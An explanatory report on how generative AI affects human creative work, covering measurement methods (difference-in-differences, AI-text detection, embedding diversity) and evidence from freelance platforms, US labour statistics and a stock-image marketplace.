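# Generative AI and Human-Made Creative Work: Displacement, Quality and Sameness in Games and Media

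## What displacement, dilution and homogenisation mean, and how they are measured

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound, video or code from a prompt. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, people have used such models to make novels, illustrations, songs and parts of video games, often in minutes and for almost nothing. The dispute that followed is about the work and income of people who already made a living from creating these things, the quality of the new output, and whether it makes culture more uniform.

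Displacement means that human creators lose jobs, income or audience because buyers or employers turn to AI output. Crowding out is narrower and means a fall in the number of human-made works, or of people making them, after AI output enters a market. Dilution is a fall in revenue or attention per work when the number of works grows faster than demand. Market expansion is growth in total sales or use after AI output arrives, and it can offset displacement. Homogenisation means that works across a collection become more alike, whatever their individual quality.

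### A market with a hundred works

Suppose a shop stocks 100 works, all made by people, and sells 1,000 copies a year at $5 each. The shop then adds 200 AI works at $3 each, and yearly sales rise to 1,300 copies, of which 500 are AI works and 800 are human works.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works on offer | 100 | 300 |
| Total sales | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Sales of human works | 1,000 | 800 |
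| Sales per human work | 10 | 8 |
| Sales per work, all works | 10 | 4.3 |
| Revenue from human works | $5,000 | $4,000 |

The market has grown by 30% and human creators have lost a fifth of their revenue. If nothing else changed that year, 300 of the 500 AI sales are new business and the other 200 replaced sales of human works. Much of the argument about AI and the arts concerns the ratio between those two numbers. *Dream machine* (2026) makes the optimistic case, which it calls the "Christmas card problem". A shopkeeper who generates a logo, or a family that generates a song for a party, never had the budget for a professional, so no artist lost a commission. That is surely right about those customers, but it leaves open how many customers are like them. The same essay concedes that AI does replace generic background music, basic templates and standard stock images, which people also sell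 for a living.

The average of 4.3 sales per work does not show whether human authors lost sales. It would be the same if human works had kept all their 1,000 sales and the AI works had sold 300 copies to new customers. The average would then have fallen only because the shop had added 200 slow sellers. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* by tracking books with no detected AI text separately from the market average. In the invented shop, the equivalent measure is the drop from 10 to 8 sales per human work.

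Dilution also matters in copyright law. Courts typically count only sales lost to works that are identical or substantially similar to the original. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* (2025), the US Copyright Office wants courts to also consider AI works that share only the original's style or category.

Crowding out may follow. Suppose 20 of the human works disappear because their makers give up, and the remaining 80 sell the same 800 copies. Sales per human work return to 10. Tracking only the surviving works would therefore show no harm, while counting works would show a fall of a fifth. But a count would miss 20 newcomers replacing 20 incumbent creators (people who were already producing before generative AI arrived), because the total would not change.

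Buyers' gains are measured separately, usually as consumer surplus. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson defining this as the gap between the most a consumer would pay and the actual price. If everyone who buys a human work would have paid up to $8, each gains $3, or $3,000 in all before AI. If buyers of AI works would have paid up to $7, each gains $4. The new total is 800 × $3 plus 500 × $4, or $4,400, so buyers gain $1,400 in the same year that human creators lose $1,000.

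A larger supply of works can improve what buyers find even when average quality falls. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation. It draws 200,000 products from a bell curve of quality, then a million from a curve whose average is half a standard deviation lower. Quality is lower in the second group on average and at every percentile. Yet its 10,000th-best product is about 1.83 standard deviations above the old average, compared with 1.64 in the first group, because there are five times as many draws. The advantage fades towards the very top of the list, where the extra draws no longer make up for the lower average.

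The remaining question is how varied the titles are. The shop has three times as many as before, but if all 200 new ones are the same vampire romance with different names, customers have hardly any more choice. Counting titles cannot show this, so it requires a measure of the distance between works, which is described below.

### Difference-in-differences

In the invented shop only one thing changed, but in real markets tastes also shift and recessions come, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of cause. The standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. For example, an art site might have two genres, fantasy portraits, which image models do well, and engineering cutaways, which they do badly.

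| Human works uploaded per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy portraits (exposed) | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Engineering cutaways (less exposed) | 800 | 720 | −80 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −220 |

The cutaways lost 80 works a month with little AI competition, so the estimate assumes the portraits would have lost 80 anyway and attributes their other 220 to AI. This depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) defines as the condition that, without the treatment, the two groups' average outcomes would have moved in parallel. The assumption cannot be tested directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) points out that data from only two dates cannot test it indirectly either, since a researcher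 needs several earlier periods to see whether the groups moved together before.

Even then, similar earlier trends only suggest that the two groups would have kept moving in parallel. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a guide to the method, recommends checking whether the test had enough statistical power to catch a real divergence, and reporting how well the result holds up if the trends were not quite parallel. It also asks for a reason behind the choice of scale, because that choice can change the estimate. The cutaways fell by 80 works, or by 10%. If the portraits would also have fallen by 10%, to 900, the effect of AI is 200 works, compared with 220 if they would have fallen by 80. Researchers must also assume no anticipation, a condition in *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025), which means that artists did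 not change their behaviour beforehand because they saw the launch coming.

In creative markets, this design can fail because artists move from one kind of work to another. Suppose 50 of the 720 cutaways came from portrait artists who switched to avoid the competition. Without them, cutaways would have fallen by 130, and the same assumption implies that portraits would also have fallen by 130 without AI. The true effect on portraits is then 170 works, which is less than the table shows. This is a realistic concern. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that, on the art site Pixiv, illustrators with more exposure to AI avoided the tags common on AI images and spread their work across more franchises.

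### Detecting AI text

To compare AI works with human ones, researchers first have to tell them apart. Some works carry an AI disclosure, a statement by the maker or seller that the work contains AI-generated material. Often there is no disclosure, so researchers use an AI detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a passage. Some detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Others measure how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies.

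The detector gives each text a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a text counts as AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) describes two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of AI texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

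Good detectors do well on clean material, but error rates vary greatly with the text and the tool. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 human-written passages. Two flagged none as AI-generated, and the third flagged 4%. Each detector missed at most 2 of 297 passages that models wrote from a bare prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% when a model had seen five samples of an author's writing and imitated the style. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open-source detector to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online came from a language model. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. A commercial detector from the same developer flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from that period.

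Such errors can distort a comparison between AI and human books. Suppose 200 of 1,000 books are by AI, and a detector flags 5% of human books and misses 20% of AI books. It flags 160 AI books and 40 human ones, so the total of 200 is correct, but 40 books are misclassified in each direction. If human books sell 10 copies each and AI books 2, the flagged books average 3.6 copies and the rest 9.6, which shrinks the true gap of 8 to 6. This example assumes that errors fall at random. If the detector mostly misses AI books whose makers took trouble over the style, and those books also sell better, the flagged group makes AI books look worse than they are, and the measured gap may be too wide.

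Detection errors also distort trends. This detector flags 5% of books in a year with no AI books and 50% in a year when 60% are AI books, so the raw share is too high in the first year and too low in the second. If the error rates are known, the flagged share can be corrected by subtracting the false positive rate, then dividing by the share of AI texts caught minus the false positive rate. For the second year that gives (50 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 60%. Visokay and colleagues apply a fuller version of this correction, with error rates that vary by language, text length and type of site.

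### Measuring how alike works are

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, so that similar items lie close together. Collective diversity is how different the works in a collection are from one another, usually measured as the average distance between embeddings over all pairs. Suppose a ghost story, a heist and a sea voyage have distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 between them, an average of 0.8. If each writer instead started from a plot idea by the same model and the distances fell to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average would be 0.4. The collection would be half as diverse by this measure, even if every new story were better than the one it replaced. Some researchers report the complement, average similarity, which is higher when works are more alike. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) gives both forms.

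An average distance can hide duplicates. Three stories with pairwise distances of 0, 1.2 and 1.2 average 0.8, although two of them are identical. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) therefore split diversity into variety (how many kinds of thing there are), balance (how evenly the items spread over those kinds) and disparity (how far apart the kinds lie). They tested 21 measures on collections built so that only one of these properties changed at a time. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three.

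Text length can be a more serious problem. Fengming Liu had earlier found that the trend in conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum shifted towards sameness after late 2022, while liberals' comments on a sister forum changed far less. Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined those comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that longer texts had more similar embeddings. Keeping the first 150 words of a comment instead of the first ten raised average similarity by eight times the reported effect. When they replaced every comment with a random one of equal length, which removed all the original content, they still got 81% of the difference-in-differences estimate. Most of the finding arose because conservatives' comments had been getting shorter for years and then stopped. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the effect disappeared.

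### Stand-ins for sales

Amazon shows a book's ratings and sales rank but not how many copies it has sold. Many other platforms don't show sales either, so researchers use reviews, ratings or bookmarks as a proxy. Reimers and Waldfogel count ratings, which they find are highly correlated with sales across a large sample of Amazon ebooks, but they name two flaws. Readers of AI books may be more or less likely to leave a rating. If one reader in 50 rates a human novel and one in 200 rates an AI novel, then after 1,000 sales each, the human novel has 20 ratings and the AI novel has 5, even though they sold equally well. Older books have also had longer to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel estimate how many ratings each book would have six years after release.

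The paper's cross-check is sales rank, which does not depend on anyone leaving a rating. But sales rank gives more weight to recent sales, and a book with no recent sales has no rank, however well it once sold. Neither ratings nor sales rank measures quality in a critic's sense. The newest version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), replaces "quality" with "usage" in its title.

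Bookmarks are an even less direct measure of income, because they are free to make. Sales records do not measure income either. Chakrabarty and colleagues have daily sales for the books they study, but their revenue figure is what readers paid before Amazon took its commission, and the records do not separate purchases from borrowing through Amazon's subscription service.

### AI-made and AI-assisted

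Many works are made partly by people and partly by AI. A novelist may have a model draft every chapter, suggest a plot or fix the commas. *MixDetect* (2026), which proposes scoring AI editing word by word, notes that light changes throughout a text can produce the same total score as heavy changes in a few places. According to Reimers and Waldfogel, Amazon requires authors to declare text that a tool created, even if they edited it substantially afterwards, but not AI assistance, and it does not pass the declarations on to customers.

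This distinction is less clear in detector results. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI editing leaves different traces in style from AI generation, so a detector trained on fully generated text may fail on edited text. On 258 texts that people had co-written with current models, one detector in the study by Visokay and colleagues flagged 94.2% and another flagged 34.1%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts after light AI editing, while GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Those flags are mistakes if the detector is meant to identify text that no person wrote, but not if it is meant to identify any use of AI.

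Researchers have to decide how much AI text makes a book count as AI. Reimers and Waldfogel count a book as AI unless the detector rates its 1,000-word preview as fully human. Chakrabarty and colleagues scan whole books and sort them into those with no AI text, those with up to 25%, and those with more than 25%. Starting the top band at 10% would put 24.9% of their titles in it, while starting it at 50% would put only 15.0% there.

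## Freelance writing and design jobs

Researchers can count AI novels or run them through a detector, but when a firm generates its own product descriptions, the only trace is the missing job advert. Economists have therefore looked for displacement on online labour platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients post short remote jobs and freelancers bid for them. The platforms' records cover demand and pay for commissioned work, but not the quality of the generated descriptions.

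### Job posts and contracts after ChatGPT

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compares job posts for writing and coding on a large global platform with posts for work that needs more manual skill, such as data entry and video editing, from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21% relative to the manual work. Zhu's account of the study for Imperial College London gives separate falls of 30% for writing and 20% for coding. Posts for image work fell 17% after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, though The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* suggests that the slump in the games industry may also have contributed.

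When other kinds of work are growing, a relative fall of 21% in job posts means a smaller actual fall. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 kinds of work. With GPT-4o's help, they labelled 12 of these substitutable, meaning that a layperson with a language model could do them about as well as an expert. Another 59 were complementary, meaning that a model at least halves an expert's time but the client still needs the expert, and 45 were unaffected. After ChatGPT's release, posts for substitutable work fell 24% relative to unaffected work. Posts for unaffected work had grown by 17%, so more than half of the gap is growth that writers and translators missed. The paper calculates the actual fall as 7% by subtracting 17 from 24, but the percentages should be compounded,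 which gives 11%. A general recession is a poor explanation for this fall, because the rest of the platform was expanding.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT was released, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with people in less affected occupations. By the same comparison, designers, image editors and artists got 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less after the image generators were released.

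Much of the gap between these numbers and the 21% fall in posts comes from how they are calculated. In most months most freelancers get no job. Hui and colleagues found that a writer's chance of getting one fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, which implies that about 12 in 100 writers found work in a typical month before ChatGPT and 10.8 did afterwards. The headline figure comes from a transformation, the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm but can handle zeros. It turns no jobs into 0 and one job into 0.88. If each working writer had one job, the average would fall from 0.106 to 0.095. Researchers usually read that change of 0.011 as a 1.1% fall, although the number of jobs would have dropped by 10%. Writers who still found work also got 4.7% fewer jobs, so the true fall is probably closer to 14% than to 2%.

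The design estimate is also weaker because the data begin only about four months before the image generators were released, which is too short a period to show whether designers and the comparison group had been following similar trends.

### Which tasks clients stopped buying

Teutloff and colleagues also estimated the change for each kind of work, again relative to unaffected work.

| Kind of work | Change in posts |
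|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
| Real estate writing | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog content | −20% |
| Fiction, editing, scripts for explainer videos | no significant fall |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

Individual estimates call for caution, since some kinds of work had trends of their own before ChatGPT, and among 71 estimates a few will look large by chance. The extremes are safer to rely on. The worst-hit jobs are ones a client can specify in a sentence and judge at a glance. They also tend to be short. Posts for substitutable work lasting up to three weeks fell by about 25% relative to unaffected work, while the estimates for longer jobs were smaller and not statistically significant. Translation between Western European languages, which language models handle best, lost more than translation involving Arabic or Hebrew.

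The number of jobs that clients filled shows a similar split. *AI and Jobs* (2023) estimates that it fell by about 24% in professional and business writing and rose by about 17% in game design and development, where ChatGPT helped people work faster without doing the job for them.

Fiction's survival is less reassuring than it looks. Teutloff and colleagues attribute it to the nuance and creativity that the work requires, but their labels and most of their data reflect what ChatGPT could do at its release, and models have improved enormously since September 2023. Their study also offers no evidence about designers. It puts graphic design and illustration in the unaffected group, because the first ChatGPT could not draw. (Removing graphic design from that group barely changed the results for writing.)

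### Pay and experience

Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid slightly more. That increase could come from the loss of low-paid jobs rather than from higher pay for the same work. Suppose clients post ten simple logo jobs at $20 each and five full brand designs at $200 each, an average of $80 a job. If half the logo jobs disappear and the price of a logo drops to $15, the average rises to $107.50, although neither kind of job pays more.

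Clients' stated budgets have the same problem, and they also record what a client expected to pay before any bids came in. Teutloff and colleagues estimate that budgets for substitutable work fell by about 12%. They report this as no significant change, but the estimate only just misses the usual threshold for significance, so it is weak evidence that budgets held steady. Applicants per post rose by about 22%, almost entirely because there were fewer posts, and that should put some downward pressure on pay.

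Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. One had belonged to a community with an unwritten rule against designing logos for less than $5, and said people now did it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced underbidders first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another asked clients why they had offered less and was told, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients could lower their offers on this basis without having tried AI. Only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, so the interviews show how prices can fall, not how often they do.

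Hui and colleagues found no sign that past jobs, past earnings, success rates, hourly rates or Upwork's "Top Rated" badge protected freelancers. If anything, the best-established freelancers lost more. One possible reason is that a chatbot raises weak writers to an acceptable standard, so clients see less point in paying for strong ones.

Beginners have also lost work, but for a different reason. Teutloff and colleagues found that posts asking for novices fell by about 15% in work that AI complements, even though total demand for that work held up. They suggest that firms' junior staff can now use AI to do work the firms used to outsource. So experience seems to help when it qualifies someone for a different, harder job, but not when it only gives them a better record at the same routine work, such as writing "About us" pages.

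### What has happened since 2024

All these platform studies end in 2023. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, extend the Upwork data to March 2026, with 2.26 million contracts won by 49,610 freelancers who were active in 2022. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win from their profile text (skills, education, work history, client reviews) and hourly rate, then measured how much each input contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of skills, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, relative to work with no exposure, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage, and contracts moved towards those who charged less. The effects were largest at the end of the period.

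Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients increasingly treat exposed workers as interchangeable. But they saw each profile only once, in March 2026, so another explanation is possible. If writers had by then used chatbots to polish their descriptions, it would be harder to tell good writers from bad ones by their profiles, even if clients valued skill as much as ever. This objection is weaker for the client reviews, which the paper reconstructs quarter by quarter. The sample also leaves out newcomers and anyone who closed an account, so it probably misses some of the people who lost most.

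*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for businesses. The share of firms' spending that went to Upwork, Fiverr and similar sites fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the firms that had paid such a site in the second quarter of 2022 paid nothing three years later. For every dollar they cut from these sites, the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent about 3 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic, and the next most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

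The ratio of 3 cents to a dollar could reflect very large savings, as Stevens argues, but it could also arise if most of the cut had little to do with AI. The sample consists of firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped anyway. A firm that found a good illustrator on Upwork and now pays her directly would also count as having stopped. The data do not separate writing and design from other work.

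Job posts fell in nearly every category on Upwork in 2025. Vollna, which sells tools to freelancers, counted 2.2 million projects there. According to Mediabistro, writing projects dropped 32% in a year, eleven of the twelve main categories shrank, and the entry-level share fell from 15% to below 9%. The decline was broader than in an earlier count reported by Entrepreneur, covering late 2022 to February 2024, when most categories grew and only writing, translation and customer service declined.

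The decline was broad, which makes AI's part in it harder to isolate. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* reports Vollna's figures, which show declines of 27% in IT and networking, 20% in translation, and 6% to 14% in legal work, data science, and sales and marketing. Writing fell 5 points more than IT and 26 points more than the least affected category. The 5-point gap surely understates AI's effect because IT is also exposed to AI, but by 2025 hardly any unexposed category was left for comparison. A weak economy, or clients leaving Upwork for other sites, could explain part of the decline across categories.

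Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, by contrast, reports growth of more than 5% a year in many non-technical categories, including graphic and presentation design. Upwork has an obvious interest in reporting growth. Still, Upwork and Vollna could both be right if clients now post fewer but larger design jobs, which would fit what Demirci and colleagues found in 2023.

### Artists in national statistics

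Freelance platforms are a small and unusual part of creative work. The average freelancer in the study by Hui and colleagues earned about $200 a month on the platform. A client can drop a single task overnight, while an employee does many tasks under a longer contract. Official statistics cover far more people and show much less harm.

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares US artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to generative AI, using data from 2017 to 2024. The exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or help with. It is about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for animators and special effects artists, and 0.04 for dancers. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others, and some estimates show a slight relative increase.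 The employment results were more mixed. In some versions of the analysis, employment growth in 2023 was weaker in the more exposed occupations.

Makridis used two sources because each misses something. The Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll survey leaves out the self-employed, who include many artists, while the Census Bureau's American Community Survey covers them. There, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, though the advantage partly faded in 2024, and they worked longer hours. Longer hours for roughly the same money would mean lower hourly pay. But hours began rising in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that November, so AI is unlikely to have started the rise.

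These results are less reassuring than they seem. The score covers language models, but illustrators compete mainly with image models. An artist who becomes a teacher no longer counts toward artists' average earnings, so that average can hold steady while people leave the field. The less exposed occupations are mostly in performance, where work collapsed in the pandemic and then recovered, so they are an awkward comparison group for composers and animators.

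Evidence from the wider workforce is similarly mixed. In a review also titled *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report falls of 20% to 50% for substitutable skills on freelance platforms, but effects below 1% in Danish data. In the United States, companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%.

The two kinds of evidence may reflect different stages of disruption. Makridis argues in the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI* that disruption could appear in hiring, contracting and bargaining before it reaches wages. Activity on freelance platforms is almost entirely hiring, contracting and bargaining, so disruption may show up there earlier. His figures also stop in 2024, before the broad fall in Upwork posts.

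## Stock images after one marketplace admitted AI pictures

Stock images are ready-made photographs and illustrations that publishers, bloggers and advertisers license instead of commissioning their own. Unlike a freelance platform, a stock image marketplace also records the AI output that competes with human work. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest of these marketplaces, which it does not name. The site began to accept AI pictures under rules that make their effect unusually easy to measure.

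### The marketplace and its comparison group

Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. On a plan that charges $30 for ten images, the contributor earns about $1 each time a buyer licenses a picture. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Contributors must label any picture they made wholly or partly with AI. Those who lie lose their accounts and gain little, because every image costs the same, whoever made it. The labels therefore let the researchers avoid the detector errors that affect studies of text. But the labels don't show how much AI was used, so a photographer who uses AI only to replace a background has to use the same label as someone who typed a prompt.

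For copyright reasons, the platform did not allow AI-generated "editorial" images, which show real brands or illustrate the news. Goldberg and Lam treat each search keyword as a small market. Their data cover 1,841 narrow keywords, with about 3.3 million images by 62,000 contributors, over 32 months. AI images were not allowed for 395 of the keywords, mostly brand names such as Starbucks or Chanel. They were allowed for the rest, such as "tennis ball" or "road rage". Goldberg and Lam compare the two groups using difference-in-differences.

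Before the policy, brand keywords and open keywords both attracted about ten contributors a month and followed roughly parallel trends. But buyers licensed 82% of new pictures in the brand keywords and only 24% in the open ones, so the two markets are quite different. AI tools outside the platform could also distort the comparison. If a blogger makes a picture of a tennis ball in Midjourney and cancels her subscription to the platform, sales fall in the open keywords, while a newspaper still needs a real photograph of a Starbucks. The study would wrongly attribute that loss to the platform's new policy. Goldberg and Lam think such cases are rare because buyers come to the platform for pictures with clear legal rights.

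### When extra pictures get in the way

More pictures give buyers more choice but also more to look through, and the paper's model captures this tradeoff. Contributors decide whether to make a picture, and whether to use AI, based on their costs. Buyers decide whether to visit the site, and each visitor looks at one picture at random and licenses it if it suits. The share of buyers who visit depends on the chance that a random picture suits, plus a bonus for the size of the collection.

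Suppose there are 2,000 potential buyers and 400 human-made pictures, each of which suits a buyer 25% of the time. If a selection of 400 pictures adds a bonus of 20 percentage points to that 25%, then 45% of buyers visit and a quarter of those buy. Contributors then add 400 AI pictures, which doubles the bonus to 40 points. The result depends on how good the new pictures are.

| AI pictures added | Chance that a random picture suits | Buyers who visit | Sales | Sales per 100 pictures |
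|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 900 | 225 | 56 |
| 400 that suit 5% of the time | 15% | 1,100 | 165 | 21 |
| 400 that suit 25% of the time | 25% | 1,300 | 325 | 41 |
| 400 that suit 60% of the time | 42.5% | 1,650 | 701 | 88 |

When the AI pictures are bad, more people visit but fewer find a picture that suits them, so sales fall. This is the congestion that critics of AI "slop" have in mind. But in this example, total sales hold steady even if AI pictures suit buyers only about 13% of the time, roughly half as often as human ones. When AI pictures are as good as human ones, total sales grow by 44%, but each picture is less likely to sell. The average picture's chance of a sale improves only when AI pictures are much better than human ones.

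Real buyers search by keyword, scroll through hundreds of thumbnails and can filter out AI images, so a bad picture probably does less damage than in the model. Congestion could still grow with volume. In a theoretical paper, *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), more AI output always raises welfare if congestion is mild, but if it is severe, welfare rises at first and then falls.

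### Output and sales

Some figures quoted in newspapers and in Goldberg and Lam's own introduction do not match the paper's tables. The regressions use logarithms, so an estimate of 0.786 means that output was multiplied by about 2.19, a rise of 119%. The introduction gives this rise as 78%. The same mistake turns a 48% rise in sales into 39%. A revised version, which Goldberg (2026) summarises in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, has different figures again.

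| Change relative to brand keywords | 2025 introduction | 2025 tables, converted | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| Active contributors | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Contributors of non-AI images | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| New non-AI images | no percentage | −20% | −15% |
| Total sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | no percentage | −32% | −28% |
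| Quality of new images | +2% | +0.9% | +10% |

The fall in non-AI sales is a more robust result than the growth in total sales. Across the 2025 paper's alternative methods, non-AI sales fall by about 32% to 44%, while total sales grow by 13% to 48%. Goldberg and Lam can see whether a picture has ever sold but not when, so they assume that any sale happened in the month of upload. The 13% figure comes from spreading sales over the following months instead, in line with a smaller sample that they checked twice, which removes most of the growth. They also count a picture that sold 500 times the same as one that sold once, so a loss of repeat sales among the most popular photographs would not show up.

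One of the checks counts pictures instead of using logarithms, so it gives a rough estimate of how much AI sales replaced human ones. In the average open keyword, total sales rose by 3.4 a month while non-AI sales fell by 3.5. AI pictures must therefore have sold about 6.9 a month, with roughly half replacing human sales and half being new sales. The rise in total sales is only weakly significant in this check, so the split could easily be 40–60 either way. By the same arithmetic, contributors added about 59 AI pictures per keyword each month, and only about one in eight sold.

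Some of the platform's new sales could also have come from rival agencies. If buyers switched because this platform now had more pictures, the study would count their purchases as market expansion, even though the industry as a whole had not gained those sales.

A picture's chance of selling fell by 4.8 percentage points, and a human-made picture's chance fell by 5.6 points. But in the 2026 version, non-AI sales fell by 28% and the number of people making non-AI images fell by 29%, so sales per remaining contributor barely changed. As in the invented shop, that average leaves out the harm to those who left.

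The 22% who left may include photographers who switched entirely to AI, because the paper counts only people who upload at least one non-AI picture in a given month. Some of them may be earning more than before. Others did stop, and most of the decline came before the policy took effect. In the six months between the announcement and the policy's start, when there were no AI pictures on the platform to compete with, the number of non-AI contributors had already fallen by 16%. Goldberg and Lam suggest that contributors disliked the policy, and quote a forum post asking "how can we compete?", but they found nobody on the forums saying they were quitting. Competition from Midjourney and similar tools outside the platform could also explain the early fall.

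The evidence that quality improved is weaker than it sounds. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on pictures from before the policy to predict which ones sold, and used its predictions as a quality score. Given one picture that sold and one that did not, the model ranks them correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score therefore means that a picture resembles pictures that sold before the policy. Non-AI pictures improved slightly on this score, which led Goldberg to tell Stanford's business school, in Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025), that "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." That is probably too simple, because sales of non-AI pictures also became more concentrated among fewer contributors, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that some of those who left had held a meaningful share of the market.

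### Niche subjects and pictures of people

The effects differ by keyword size and by whether a keyword's pictures mainly show people. The cutoff between niche and large keywords is 374 images before the policy. The figures are the 2025 estimates converted to percentages, except in the last row.

| | Niche | Large | No people | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | +163% | +85% | +87% | +145% |
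| New non-AI images | −13% | −25% | −23% | −17% |
| Total sales | +63% | +35% | +33% | +59% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −23% | −38% | −31% | −32% |
| Chance that a non-AI image sells (points) | −7 | −4 | −4 | −7 |

AI output and total sales grew most in niche keywords. Goldberg and Lam infer that these subjects had few pictures because they were expensive to photograph, not because nobody wanted them. If low demand had been the reason, cheaper production would not have raised sales so much. Small publishers looking for obscure subjects probably gained the most in this market.

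In the paper's tables, human output and human sales both fell by less in niche keywords than in large ones. The chance that any one human picture would sell fell by more in niche keywords, because contributors did not cut production as fast as buyers moved away. That is a real problem for people who specialise in rare subjects, but the overall results are milder than the paper's abstract, which calls niche markets "particularly at risk", and its introduction, which describes production there tipping almost completely to AI.

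The platform requires a model release, a signed permission, from anyone recognisable in a picture. This is a legal hurdle for AI pictures too, since an AI face may resemble a real person. Goldberg and Lam argue that photographers can use releases to set their work apart, which would help human and AI pictures coexist. Photographers cut back less in keywords with people, but their sales there still fell by 32%, practically the same as in keywords without people, and each picture's chance of selling fell further. I would not call that protection, because they kept working for a smaller return.

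### Whether the pictures became more varied

Goldberg and Lam's tables show that new images moved 2.8% to 3.5% further from the old ones, depending on the distance measure. Their introduction gives the increase in variety as 28% to 35%, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point.

Even the smaller figure does not measure collective diversity. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each keyword's old pictures and measured how far new pictures lay from that average. Their formal measure of variety is how much those distances vary within a month, and it rose by about 6%. Neither measure involves comparing the new pictures with one another. Suppose 100 photographs of tennis balls all have a similarity of 0.66 to the old average, so their distances do not vary. Someone then uploads 100 copies of one picture of a glowing tennis ball in space, each with a similarity of 0.50. The new pictures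 are further from the old average and the spread rises from zero to 0.08, so both measures increase even though the collection has gained only one distinct picture.

The platform's moderators reject redundant uploads, so AI did not fill it with near-copies. But for a few keywords, maps of the image embeddings show AI pictures landing away from the older images and clustering together. The 2026 version of Goldberg's paper gives this more weight, reporting that AI production is heavily concentrated, which may limit its value to the market, while people working without AI have moved into niches. These results are closer to those of laboratory experiments in which AI made people's work more alike. They also fit Kim and colleagues' finding that illustrators on Pixiv moved away from tags common among AI images.

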